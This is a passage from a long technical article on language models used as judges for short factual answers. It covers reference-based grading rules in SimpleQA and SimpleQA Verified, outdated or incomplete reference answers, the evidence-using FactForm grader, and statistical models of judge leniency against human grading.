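Krumdick and colleagues also showed judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. They ran each pair in both orders and counted a changed choice as a tie. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.85 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.39 to 0.87. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.28 without a reference, 0.14 with its own answer as the reference and 0.80 with the human-written one.

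Even with a reference to compare against, simpler programs judged answers less well than language models did. Krumdick and colleagues tested such programs on the same pairs by choosing whichever answer was more similar to the human reference. Measures based on shared words reached a kappa of at most 0.26. The best text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, reached 0.38. The weakest language-model judge reached 0.50. A right and a wrong solution to the same finance problem can share most of their wording, so similarity is a poor guide to which one agrees with the reference.

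Kranti and Vajjala varied whether the prompt included the reference answer and where it appeared. In the most extreme case, adding the reference reversed 85% of a judge's verdicts. On a sample that people had graded, the reversals mostly brought the judge closer to the human verdicts. A reversal rate as high as 85% shows that a judge's verdicts without a reference may be very unreliable on material it doesn't know.

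A small judge can be unreliable even with a reference answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) collected answers from six systems to 755 questions about perovskites, a family of materials for solar cells. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Without the reference answers, two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With them, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached a kappa of 0.67, accepting 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejecting 16.6% of the correct ones. A much smaller Qwen model had far higher, near-perfect agreement on MATH.

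Because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about four to one, there were more of those false acceptances (roughly 370) than false rejections (about 150), and about a third of the answers Qwen3-14B accepted were wrong. Its grades put the systems' accuracy at 25.2%, nearly five points too high, and another judge's grades, made with the same references, put it at 32.5%. Measured quantities may be harder to match than the expressions in MATH because they can differ in units and rounding.

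### Writing the comparison as instructions

Both research groups tried to stop the judge from questioning the reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues wrote "The reference answer is always correct" into their prompt and had the judge start by comparing the two answers. Chandak and colleagues went further by telling the judge that it did "NOT NEED to assess the correctness of the response". When they gave the judge no reference, they asked for a verdict "to the best of your knowledge".

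A matching prompt also has to define a match. For Chandak and colleagues, the candidate must contain at least as much information as the reference. "Labrador" therefore matches the reference "dog", but "dog" wouldn't match "Labrador". For a numerical answer c and a reference r, the condition is

|c − r| / mean(c, r) < 1%

The candidate may also include "additional possible correct answers". This brings some verification back in, because the judge can only tell whether an additional answer is correct by using what it knows. (The prompt without a reference contains the same formula for numbers, although the judge has no r to put into it.)

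### SimpleQA's grading rules

A much more detailed prompt comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they tried to choose questions that could be graded by comparison with the reference alone. Each question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change over time, so a writer had to ask "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" instead of "when". A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the dataset only if the two answers agreed. Wei and colleagues aimed to avoid collecting unsuitable questions in the first place, whereas Chandak and colleagues filtered them out afterwards.

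The judge, a ChatGPT model, gives one of three grades. An answer is correct if it contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference. Otherwise it is "not attempted", which covers refusals and admissions of ignorance. The third grade reveals differences between systems that the percentage of correct answers alone would hide. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and hardly ever declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, but it left 35.0% unanswered and so got far fewer wrong (36.1%).

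Most of the prompt is examples, many about the names of Barack Obama's children, with "Malia and Sasha" as the reference answer. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is graded incorrect because of the extra name. "Malia" alone is also incorrect, presumably because giving one name implies there are no others. If the system adds that there are two children but it isn't sure of the other's name, the grade becomes "not attempted".

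Uncertain wording doesn't change the grade. A system that names Malia and Sasha but says it would have to double-check is marked correct, and one that says "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" is marked incorrect. Wei and colleagues also mark a system incorrect if it offers several pairs of names without choosing one, even when one of the pairs is right. Otherwise a system could improve its score by listing guesses.

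Numbers have to be right to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k" citations, 124k and 115k are correct and 113k is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted. The tolerance therefore depends on how somebody happened to write the reference. "120k" allows an error of about 4%, but a reference of 8,282 allows none. One of the prompt's examples breaks the rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, on the grounds that the question already specifies metres. The example is meant to show that a system may leave out the unit, but it could just as easily lead a judge to accept errors of two centimetres.

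Other rules allow answers to omit details that the question implies or doesn't ask for. "San Francisco" is enough when the reference is "San Francisco, California", and "Michelle" is enough when the question asks for the name of Obama's wife. If the question asks for the episode in which two characters marry and the reference gives its number and title, either is enough. Misspelt names are accepted if they are clearly the same name, so "Hyoong Won Choong" matches "Hyung Won Chung". Wang and colleagues had counted misspelt names as wrong in EVOUNA, so the same answer could be graded differently under the two sets of rules.

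Wei and colleagues checked only informally how well the judge follows these rules. They read 100 answers with each grade and disagreed with two of the 300 verdicts. That is reassuring, but a small error rate within one grade can greatly distort a weak system's score. The judge graded 8.6% of GPT-4o-mini's answers correct and 90.5% incorrect. If one in 100 of those "incorrect" verdicts were mistaken, the judge would have missed nearly a tenth of the system's right answers.

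In a separate check on the dataset, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge graded 56 of the answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and found that the judge had wrongly rejected 15. Of the other 41, seven were incomplete, six contradicted the source that the person had cited, and 28 pointed to faults in the questions or references. They estimated from those 28 that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

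Fifteen errors in 56 looks much worse than two in 300, but the two results are compatible. The third person was nearly always right, so the judge had about 959 correct answers to grade and wrongly rejected 1.6% of them. There were few wrong answers to reject, so even that low rate made up 27% of the rejections. For a system that gets half the questions right, the same rate would account for less than 2% of the rejections. As systems improve, then, more and more of their apparent errors are the judge's. (This assumes that the 944 answers the judge passed were all correct, which nobody checked.)

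### What SimpleQA Verified changed

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, and its faults became more noticeable as scores rose. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions and revised the prompt. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), reduced the share of overrepresented topics, and left out questions whose source websites restrict use by AI companies. They also dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That is 12%, well above the original estimate of 3%. Part of the difference may come from how they selected questions. At several steps they preferred questions that leading models had got wrong, and a model may be marked wrong because the reference is faulty.

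To find weaknesses in the prompt, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times, with its output set to be highly random. They then read the answers whose grades varied most. Some were correct but added information or corrected something in the question. Others gave approximate numbers, said that no information existed, or discussed the topic without answering the question.

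In the biggest change, Haas and colleagues dropped the rule about significant figures and wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference. Small counts and other exact quantities, 44% of the numerical questions, still need an exact match. Numbers from roughly 51 to 10,000 usually get a margin of 1%, and larger ones 5%. The reference for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 changed from "8,282" to "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)", so a system that answers 8,333 now passes. People set the margin in advance, which leaves less to the judge's discretion. Rewriting the numerical references raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

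The margins can produce odd results. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the new reference accepts any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

Haas and colleagues also had the judge consider only the part of a response that directly answered the question and ignore the rest unless it contradicted the reference. The legal benchmark *Beyond Case Law* shows why such a rule is useful. Its judge treated the official answer as the absolute standard, and most of its false rejections occurred when that answer was brief and the system gave more specific details. Its few false acceptances tended to be generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

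The third change affects answers that list several possibilities. Under the new rules, a system may mention more than one candidate if it eventually settles on one, and the judge grades that one. If it never settles, the grade is now "not attempted", where the old prompt had "incorrect". The table shows how this and the new number ranges affect particular answers:

| Reference | Candidate answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
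|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to double-check | correct | correct |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia, Sasha, and Susan | incorrect | incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha | Three possible pairs of names, no choice between them | incorrect | not attempted |
| 120k | 124k | correct | incorrect |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 | correct | incorrect |
| 8,282 | 8,333 | incorrect | correct |

Haas and colleagues say they want to make sure that listing guesses brings no benefit. It isn't obvious that the new grade serves this purpose better than the old one. Both versions of the benchmark combine the three grades into an F-score. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, it is

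F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An incorrect answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted one. A system with 40 correct, 50 incorrect and 10 unattempted answers scores 42.1. If ten of its incorrect answers were undecided lists, and the judge now grades them as not attempted, its score rises to 44.4. The new rule as written is therefore more lenient, although it may still help if the judge applied the old rule inconsistently.

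The revised prompt has 1,124 words, up from 963, and the judge is GPT-4.1. Haas and colleagues give examples of verdicts that the revised prompt corrects, but they don't report how often its verdicts match people's overall.

Other benchmarks use strict comparison with different grades. According to Chandak and colleagues, the judges for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and BrowseComp, a test of web research, match answers to a reference. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark in the style of SimpleQA, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to identify the final answer in each response, compare it with the reference and return 1 or 0. Extra information doesn't lower the grade if the core answer is right. There is no separate grade for declining to answer, so if the reference is "May", a response that names no month gets 0, as does "June".

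## The case for checking facts beyond the reference

A judge that compares answers perfectly will still reject a correct answer if the dataset's list of reference answers omits it. Repeating the grading or averaging several judges doesn't help, because every judge uses the same faulty list. OpenAI tried to avoid the problem in SimpleQA by choosing questions with a single answer that doesn't change over time, but many questions in older datasets don't meet that condition. Some researchers therefore want the judge to check beyond the reference when the candidate answer disagrees with it.

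### How reference answers fail

Some reference lists leave out acceptable answers, as NQ-open does with the Postal Service in its question about government monopolies. Another example comes from EVOUNA, where one question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference is Moonee Ponds, with or without the state. Moonee Ponds is a suburb of Melbourne, and people who checked the facts accepted "Melbourne". (A strict grader would call this an underspecified answer, so how often references are incomplete depends partly on how much precision one demands.)

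Other references were once right but are now out of date. EVOUNA gives "Cleveland" and the misspelling "Clevelnad" as the largest city in Ohio, which is now Columbus. Wang and colleagues tried to filter out answers that change over time, but their filter missed those that stay the same for decades before changing.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tried to measure how common outdated references are. One of their examples is SelfAware, a 2023 dataset that still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. They had a language model pick out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers, and had a model compare these with the references. The last column multiplies the two before it:

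| Benchmark | Released | Answer can change | Outdated, among those | Outdated, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are rough. People checked 105 of the search results and found about 90% accurate, so some of the apparent changes are search errors. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, on which random guesses would disagree with the reference half the time, so the 64% disagreement is probably due in part to the method. The comparisons between answers look unreliable too. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to over 99% of the questions with outdated references and to only 17% of the rest, which is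 hard to believe. Even taken at face value, the table suggests that only a small part of TriviaQA and Natural Questions is outdated.

References can also be wrong from the start. Wang and colleagues removed a question from EVOUNA about the times between which the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, for which the reference was "till September". Feng and colleagues audited the references for 52 questions from three datasets and found that 11 of the reference lists were partly wrong. One gave only the end of a river, though the question was about both its source and its end.

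One remedy is to correct the references without changing the judge. Besides dropping questions from SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues corrected some of its answers, using several models with web search to find conflicts between sources. They also fixed dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question. This work has to be done only once, and the judge can then keep comparing answers without any source text. But corrected references will also go out of date, and nobody can list every right answer to an open question.

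### People look up the facts for 400 answers

Feng and colleagues used a sample of 998 answers, each to a different question, to estimate how often EVOUNA's labels are factually wrong. They drew almost equal numbers from each combination of dataset, system and EVOUNA label, so about half the sample was labeled "incorrect". They had not used any of these questions while developing their own grader, FactForm.

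They first graded all 998 answers automatically and sealed the scores, then had people label 400 of them. The 400 included all 167 answers on which FactForm clearly differed from at least one of three judges that used only the references. The other 233 were drawn at random from the remaining 831, so each counts as about 3.6 answers in the estimates to keep the disputed answers from being heavily overrepresented.

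Two annotators, who were told not to use language models, independently looked up the facts and recorded a source for each label. Their kappa was 0.74 overall, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements. Kappa was 0.85 on the random answers but only 0.50 on those the graders disagreed about, so the labels for that second group are less certain. The final count was 272 correct answers, 112 incorrect answers, and 16 that were refusals or impossible to decide.

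The resulting error rates are about 30% for answers marked incorrect and 4% for those marked correct, but the two groups usually differ greatly in size. Suppose EVOUNA's labels mark 80 of a system's 100 answers correct. At these rates, about six of the 20 answers marked incorrect are really correct, and three or four of the 80 marked correct are really wrong. Nearly ten labels would then be wrong, but the system's score would be only two or three points too low.

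Missing references probably don't account for the whole 30%. Someone checking facts might also pass the misspelt names that EVOUNA counts as wrong.

### How FactForm grades an answer

Feng and colleagues designed FactForm after noticing that a judge's errors were lopsided. On 624 development answers, a judge that compared them with the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, while a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. (Their wider aim was to stop faulty labels from affecting the choice of a method for estimating a model's confidence.)

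FactForm first collects evidence from Wikipedia. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three short search queries. A program takes pages from the top results and keeps about 4,000 characters of text, preferring paragraphs that share words with the question and the queries. In a second call, the model condenses this text into a note of at most six sentences, which should give every acceptable answer that the passages support. If the passages don't settle the question, the note records that instead, as happened for 212 of the 998 questions. The search doesn't use the candidate answer, so a confidently stated wrong answer can't bias the results towards pages that seem to support it.

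The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the candidate answer. It fills in a form with five fields, in this order:

1. **Commitment:** whether the candidate gives a single answer, several without choosing, or none.
2. **Relation to the references:** equivalent, more specific, coarser, partial or different. The judge must ignore the note here.
3. **Verdict from the note:** supports, contradicts or silent. The judge fills this in only if the answer didn't match a reference.
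4. **Verdict from its own knowledge:** correct, incorrect or unsure. The judge gets this far only if the answer is different from the references and the note is silent.
5. **Material error:** whether the answer contains a false statement about the very thing the question asks.

The judge also estimates the probability, h, that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. It doesn't choose the grade itself. A program looks up a value for the path through the form and multiplies it by 0.25 if there is a material error. With B as the result, the final score is

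s = 0.9B + 0.1h

The table gives the value for each path, how many answers took it, and how many of those people judged correct, weighted to represent the full sample:

| Path through the form | Value | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
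| Coarser, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Partial, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, judge's knowledge: correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, judge's knowledge: unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, judge's knowledge: incorrect | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |
| Several answers, no choice | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| No answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |

The note determines the grade for about a quarter of the answers, and the judge's own knowledge for about one in seven. The value for several answers looks too low, since people accepted most of them, though SimpleQA's original prompt is even stricter.

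For example, suppose the candidate is "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus" and the reference is Cleveland. The candidate gives a single answer that differs from the reference, so a plain comparison would reject it. In FactForm the judge then checks the note, which supports Columbus, so the value is 1. The judge skips the knowledge field and finds no material error, which leaves B at 1. If h is 0.99, the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999. Feng and colleagues report an average of 1.00 over two runs, while their correct/incorrect judge gave 0. If the note had contained nothing relevant, the judge could still have accepted Columbus from its own knowledge, but with a value of 0.75 the score would have been only 0.774.

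The same procedure can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. One question was which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength equates to a gale. The reference is 8 and the candidate answered 9, which people judged wrong. The note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9, and FactForm gave the candidate's answer a score of 0.98.

### What the evidence and the form contributed

To compare graders that return scores between 0 and 1, Feng and colleagues used the balanced error, the average of the credit given to wrong answers and the credit withheld from right ones. They also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All the graders below used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

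| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only, correct/incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| References only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| References only, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |
| FactForm without the note | about 0.06 | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.974 |

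FactForm met every criterion that Feng and colleagues had set before drawing the sample. It still had the lowest balanced error whichever annotator's labels they used to settle all the disputes.

FactForm improves on the correct/incorrect judge only by rejecting fewer right answers. It gives wrong answers more than twice as much credit as that judge does, so which grader is better depends on the system being tested. If these rates held elsewhere, the correct/incorrect judge would be more accurate overall for any system that gets fewer than about 28% of its answers right. Weak systems often score below that on hard benchmarks, as GPT-4o-mini did on SimpleQA.

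The result without the note weakens the argument that judges need outside evidence. With nothing to look up, the judge had a balanced error of 0.087, which kept about 0.025 of the 0.035 improvement over the best reference-only judge. The form let the judge use its own knowledge after a mismatch, whereas the reference-only prompts told it to use only the supplied evidence. Most of the benefit may therefore come from letting the judge doubt the reference and giving it a fixed procedure for doing so.

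The note did help where the references had failed. On answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA, the balanced error was 0.156 with the note, 0.214 without it, and at least 0.316 for the reference-only judges. Feng and colleagues also gave the note to those three judges without changing their instructions. The balanced error of the correct/incorrect judge fell from 0.112 to 0.095, and the other two improved by similar amounts.

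The judge's output format also mattered. When Feng and colleagues kept the note and the grading rules but asked the judge for only a probability, the balanced error was 0.092 and the scores varied more between runs. The exact values in the score table made little difference, as 729 variations gave balanced errors between 0.073 and 0.081.

### Where plain comparison did as well or better

On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.244, compared with 0.192 for the correct/incorrect judge. Both errors are high for answers that are nearly all right because the few wrong ones, about 4%, determine half of the balanced error. FactForm is poor at catching these because it accepts a reference match without consulting the note, so it repeats most of the reference's mistakes. The correct/incorrect judge with the note added did best on these answers, at 0.092. Feng and colleagues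 concede that FactForm may not be worth the extra cost when references are complete and current. On their pilot answers, too, the correct/incorrect judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.046 against 0.069.

FactForm's scores also depended more on the judge model. Feng and colleagues graded the answers again with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and compared its scores with DeepSeek's. The average difference was 0.033 for FactForm and about 0.02 for the two reference-only judges. Nearly all of FactForm's difference came from 4.4% of the answers, on which the two models took different paths through the form and their scores differed by 0.69 on average. A single early field can set the score to 1 or 0, so small differences in interpretation can produce opposite grades. Anyone using FactForm to compare systems would have to use the same judge model throughout.

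With Terra as the judge, FactForm lost its advantage in balanced error, scoring 0.096 against 0.052 to 0.082 for the reference-only judges. That comparison favors the reference-only judges, because under their prompts Terra declined to grade many of the answers, and these were probably harder than average. On the 285 answers that every grader scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the others' was about 0.05, a difference that could be due to chance. FactForm still ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.982 against at most 0.970. But the main result, FactForm's lower balanced error, comes from only one judge model.

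FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer for two runs, roughly four times the $0.0008 for a reference-only judge. The ratio falls when many systems answer the same questions, because the same note can be reused for each system's answer. With ten systems, it would be a little under three at the same prices. Both amounts are small, but the ratio matters to anyone who grades millions of answers during training.

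The tests covered only short factual questions in English, with Wikipedia as the only source. The note will more often lack the relevant fact when Wikipedia covers a topic poorly. Errors in Wikipedia, including deliberately planted ones, can lead to wrong grades. A current page can also mislead the judge when the question concerns an earlier date.

### Giving the judge evidence

A judge with a retrieved note is no longer grading without context. In the notation v = LLM(q, r, c), the prompt now has a fourth input, e, the evidence:

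v = LLM(q, r, c, e)

This changes both what the judge reads and what its verdict means. Accepting Columbus is an error for Lee and colleagues, who define correctness by the reference, but correct for Feng and colleagues, who define it by the facts.

The argument for accepting the extra input is that the other three inputs may not be enough to establish the truth. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for automated judges in general. A judge with a fixed prompt can use only the supplied material and what it learned in training. If neither contains the deciding fact, such as whether a stated drug dose agrees with current prescribing information, the judge has to guess. The survey therefore favours judges that can search, run code or inspect files before reaching a verdict. However, its comparison of five such judges on three benchmarks found uneven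 gains. Those benchmarks mostly test which answer people prefer, so they may not reward a judge for finding evidence.

FactForm is a modest version of this idea. Its search follows a fixed procedure, and the note works much like a second reference answer, which a model writes from current sources. The judge still mostly compares texts, but it can match an answer to either the reference or the note.

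Extra evidence is less useful when the reference already settles the question. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge in the prompt, and 0.645 with neither. The reference had an advantage partly because the correct answers repeated it. On summaries, where many texts are acceptable, a reference seemed to make the judge object to correct sentences, although under one of the two scoring methods the effect could have been due to chance.

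## How closely judges agree with human graders

The people who labelled answers for FactForm often disagreed on the disputed cases, so it is hard to tell which of the judges' apparent errors were real. Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task on which people nearly always agree, so a judge that disagrees with them is probably wrong.

### Nine systems and 400 quiz questions

Thakur and colleagues drew 400 random questions from TriviaQA and collected answers from nine systems: base and chat versions of Llama 2 in three sizes, base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has been trained further to follow instructions. Every prompt to these systems included five sample questions with short answers. Eleven language models then graded the 3,600 answers. One of them, JudgeLM, was built specifically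 for judging.

Thakur and colleagues had three people grade 1,200 answers by two models to measure how well humans agree. On average, each person agreed with the majority verdict on 98.5% of the answers (Scott's pi of 0.96). They considered this high enough to use one human grader per answer from then on.

The table compares some of the judges, and two string measures, with the human verdicts. The score errors are the judge's score for a system minus the score from human grading, in percentage points:

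| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score error | Largest score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | +2.7 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | +1.4 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −1.2 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | +2.7 | +14.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | +9.7 | +18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +10.1 | +18.3 |
| Containment | 0.64 | −14.8 | −21.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | +13.3 | +26.3 |
| Exact match | 0.47 | −29.2 | −56.3 |
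| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | +2.1 | +17.3 |

The best judges are 0.08 below the human figure, but the comparison slightly favors people. Thakur and colleagues compared each person with a majority that included that person's own vote, whereas they compared each judge with a single person. When three people split on an answer, one of them disagrees with the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two people therefore disagree twice as often as one person disagrees with the majority, or about 3% of the time here, which corresponds to a pi of roughly 0.92. Measured the same way as the judges, people are only about 0.04 ahead.

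Percent agreement makes the weaker judges look better than they are. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers, but it overrated the nine systems by 13 points on average. A small average error can also be misleading. Gemma 2B's average error was only 2.1 points because it overrated some systems by up to 17 points and underrated others by nearly as much, so the errors largely cancelled out.

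According to Thakur and colleagues, judges with a pi above 0.8 gave scores within 5 points of the human ones. But their score table contains two larger errors, of 7.5 and 8.3 points, both for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. That system's answers were unusual in that only 0.25% exactly matched a reference, while people accepted 56.5%. For the other eight systems, the three best judges stayed within 5 points.

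Thakur and colleagues also recalculated pi on five random subsets of 300 questions, and it varied very little for any of the language models. But any two of these subsets share most of their questions, so a new set of 400 questions would probably change the results more.

### Which wrong answers judges accept

The judges varied much more in how many wrong answers they caught than in how many right answers they accepted. To see which wrong answers judges miss, Thakur and colleagues classified the mistakes in 900 answers from the base Llama 2 7B model and checked how often two of the best judges had marked them incorrect. Their example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the reference answer is Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I.

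| Kind of error | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many entities | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Underspecified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Other | An apology for not knowing the answer | 20.0% | 40.0% |

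Both judges rejected nearly every answer that named the wrong person or thing but accepted most underspecified answers. The figures for "too few" and "other" are all multiples of 20%, so they may come from only five or ten answers each. Even so, it is odd that either judge marked an admission of ignorance as correct.

The low figures for underspecified answers partly reflect how Thakur and colleagues set up the test. They told the human graders to fail such answers, but in their main prompt, of 58 tokens, they told the judges only to decide from the references whether the answer was correct. In the Tudor example, "Edward" can only mean Edward VI, and many quizmasters would accept it. GPT-4 Turbo may have applied a reasonable standard that differed from the one given to the human graders.

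The other three prompts give some idea of how much instructions help. One is even shorter than the main prompt. Another, of 245 tokens, adds grading rules, including that an answer must contain all the information in the reference. Under another of its rules, two answers don't match if matching them requires world knowledge, so "Jicheng" would fail as an answer when the reference is "Peking". The longest prompt, of 301 tokens, repeats the human graders' guidelines with their examples, including the rule about underspecified answers.

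GPT-4 Turbo and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models agreed with people slightly more as the prompts got longer. The weaker judges agreed less, and Thakur and colleagues suggest that they couldn't follow so many instructions at once. But the longest prompt is also inconsistent. It specifies a one-word answer, "correct" or "incorrect", and then allows "maybe correct" if the judge is unsure. That line comes from the guidelines for human graders and may well have caused a small model to make errors.

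In another test, the judges graded four kinds of dummy answers: a reference copied word for word, "Yes", "Sure", and the question repeated. They were good at rejecting the repeated question but less reliable with "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B accepted many of these dummy answers, despite agreeing fairly well with people on real ones. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an irrelevant answer may mistakenly grade one of the references instead, but they didn't test this.

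Some judges also rejected answers identical to a reference. This mistake is easy to prevent by running exact match first. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a judge only for answers that failed exact match, and found that this gave nearly the same scores as having the judge grade every answer.

### A model of leniency

Thakur and colleagues describe a judge's errors with two probabilities. With probability Pc, the judge applies the grading standard and gives the right verdict. Otherwise it in effect tosses a biased coin, which gives the verdict "correct" with probability P+ whether the answer is right or wrong. The chances that the judge accepts a right answer and a wrong answer are then

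A_right = Pc + (1 − Pc) · P+

A_wrong = (1 − Pc) · P+

Thakur and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 Turbo has a Pc of 0.87 and a P+ of 0.69. By these estimates, it accepts about 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and about 96% of right ones (0.87 + 0.09). Pc is lower than the judge's accuracy because some of its guesses are right.

The same equations give Pc and P+ for any judge whose two acceptance rates are known. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

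Pc = A_right − A_wrong

and the second equation then gives

P+ = A_wrong / (1 − Pc)

P+ is above 0.5 for ten of the eleven judges, and Thakur and colleagues conclude that judges tend to say "correct" when in doubt. They call this leniency bias. It doesn't follow that these judges report scores that are too high. If s is the share of answers that are really right, the judge reports a score of s · A_right + (1 − s) · A_wrong. Substituting the two equations and subtracting s gives the error in the score:

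error = (1 − Pc)(P+ − s)

The score is too high if P+ is greater than s and too low if it is smaller. GPT-4 Turbo's P+ of 0.69 is almost the same as the systems' average accuracy of 70%, so its two kinds of mistakes should nearly cancel out. The formula predicts an average error of −0.1 points, and the actual error was −1.2. For Llama 3 70B, which has a P+ of 0.90, the formula predicts an average error of +2.6 points, and the actual error was +2.7.

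The formula fits some of the weaker judges badly. With JudgeLM's published values, 0.68 and 0.19, it predicts scores about 16 points too low, but in the paper's score table JudgeLM overrates the systems by nearly 5 points on average. JudgeLM's P+ of 0.19 is probably a mistake, since every other judge's P+ is at least 0.5.

### Why some judges look lenient and others strict

The same calculation works for two studies from earlier sections, *Beyond Case Law* and the perovskite benchmark. Both report how often the judge made each kind of mistake, so Pc and P+ can be worked out from their figures:

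| Judge and task | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Pc | P+ | Answers right, according to people | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, TriviaQA | 96% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 70% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, TriviaQA | 99% | 12% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 70% | +2.7 |
| GPT-4o, statutes | 85% | 3% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 72% | −9.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, perovskites | 83% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.38 | 20% | +4.8 |

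GPT-4 Turbo on quiz questions and GPT-4o on statutes have similar values of Pc, but their errors tend in opposite directions. When uncertain, Qwen3-14B is more likely to mark an answer incorrect than correct, yet it overstates the systems' accuracy because its P+ of 0.38 is well above the share of answers that were right (20%).

The prompts explain some of the difference between the two GPT-4 judges. The statute judge's prompt required an answer to be factually correct and also "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". The official answers to the statute questions are often a paragraph long, so a short answer can easily seem incomplete. The quiz judge's prompt did not require comprehensiveness, and its reference answers were names and dates.

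Human graders failed underspecified quiz answers but passed underspecified answers about statutes, while the prompts differed in the opposite direction. This made the quiz judge look lenient and the statute judge look strict, so neither result is good evidence of whether GPT-4 models are inherently lenient.

P+ can also change with the kind of mistakes a system makes. The model treats all wrong answers alike, but GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of wrong entities and only 34% of underspecified answers. At those rates, GPT-4 Turbo would accept about 2 of 100 wrong answers from a system whose errors are all wrong entities, and about 66 of 100 from a system whose errors are all underspecified answers. An estimate of P+ from one system may therefore be far off for another.

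### Agreement in other studies

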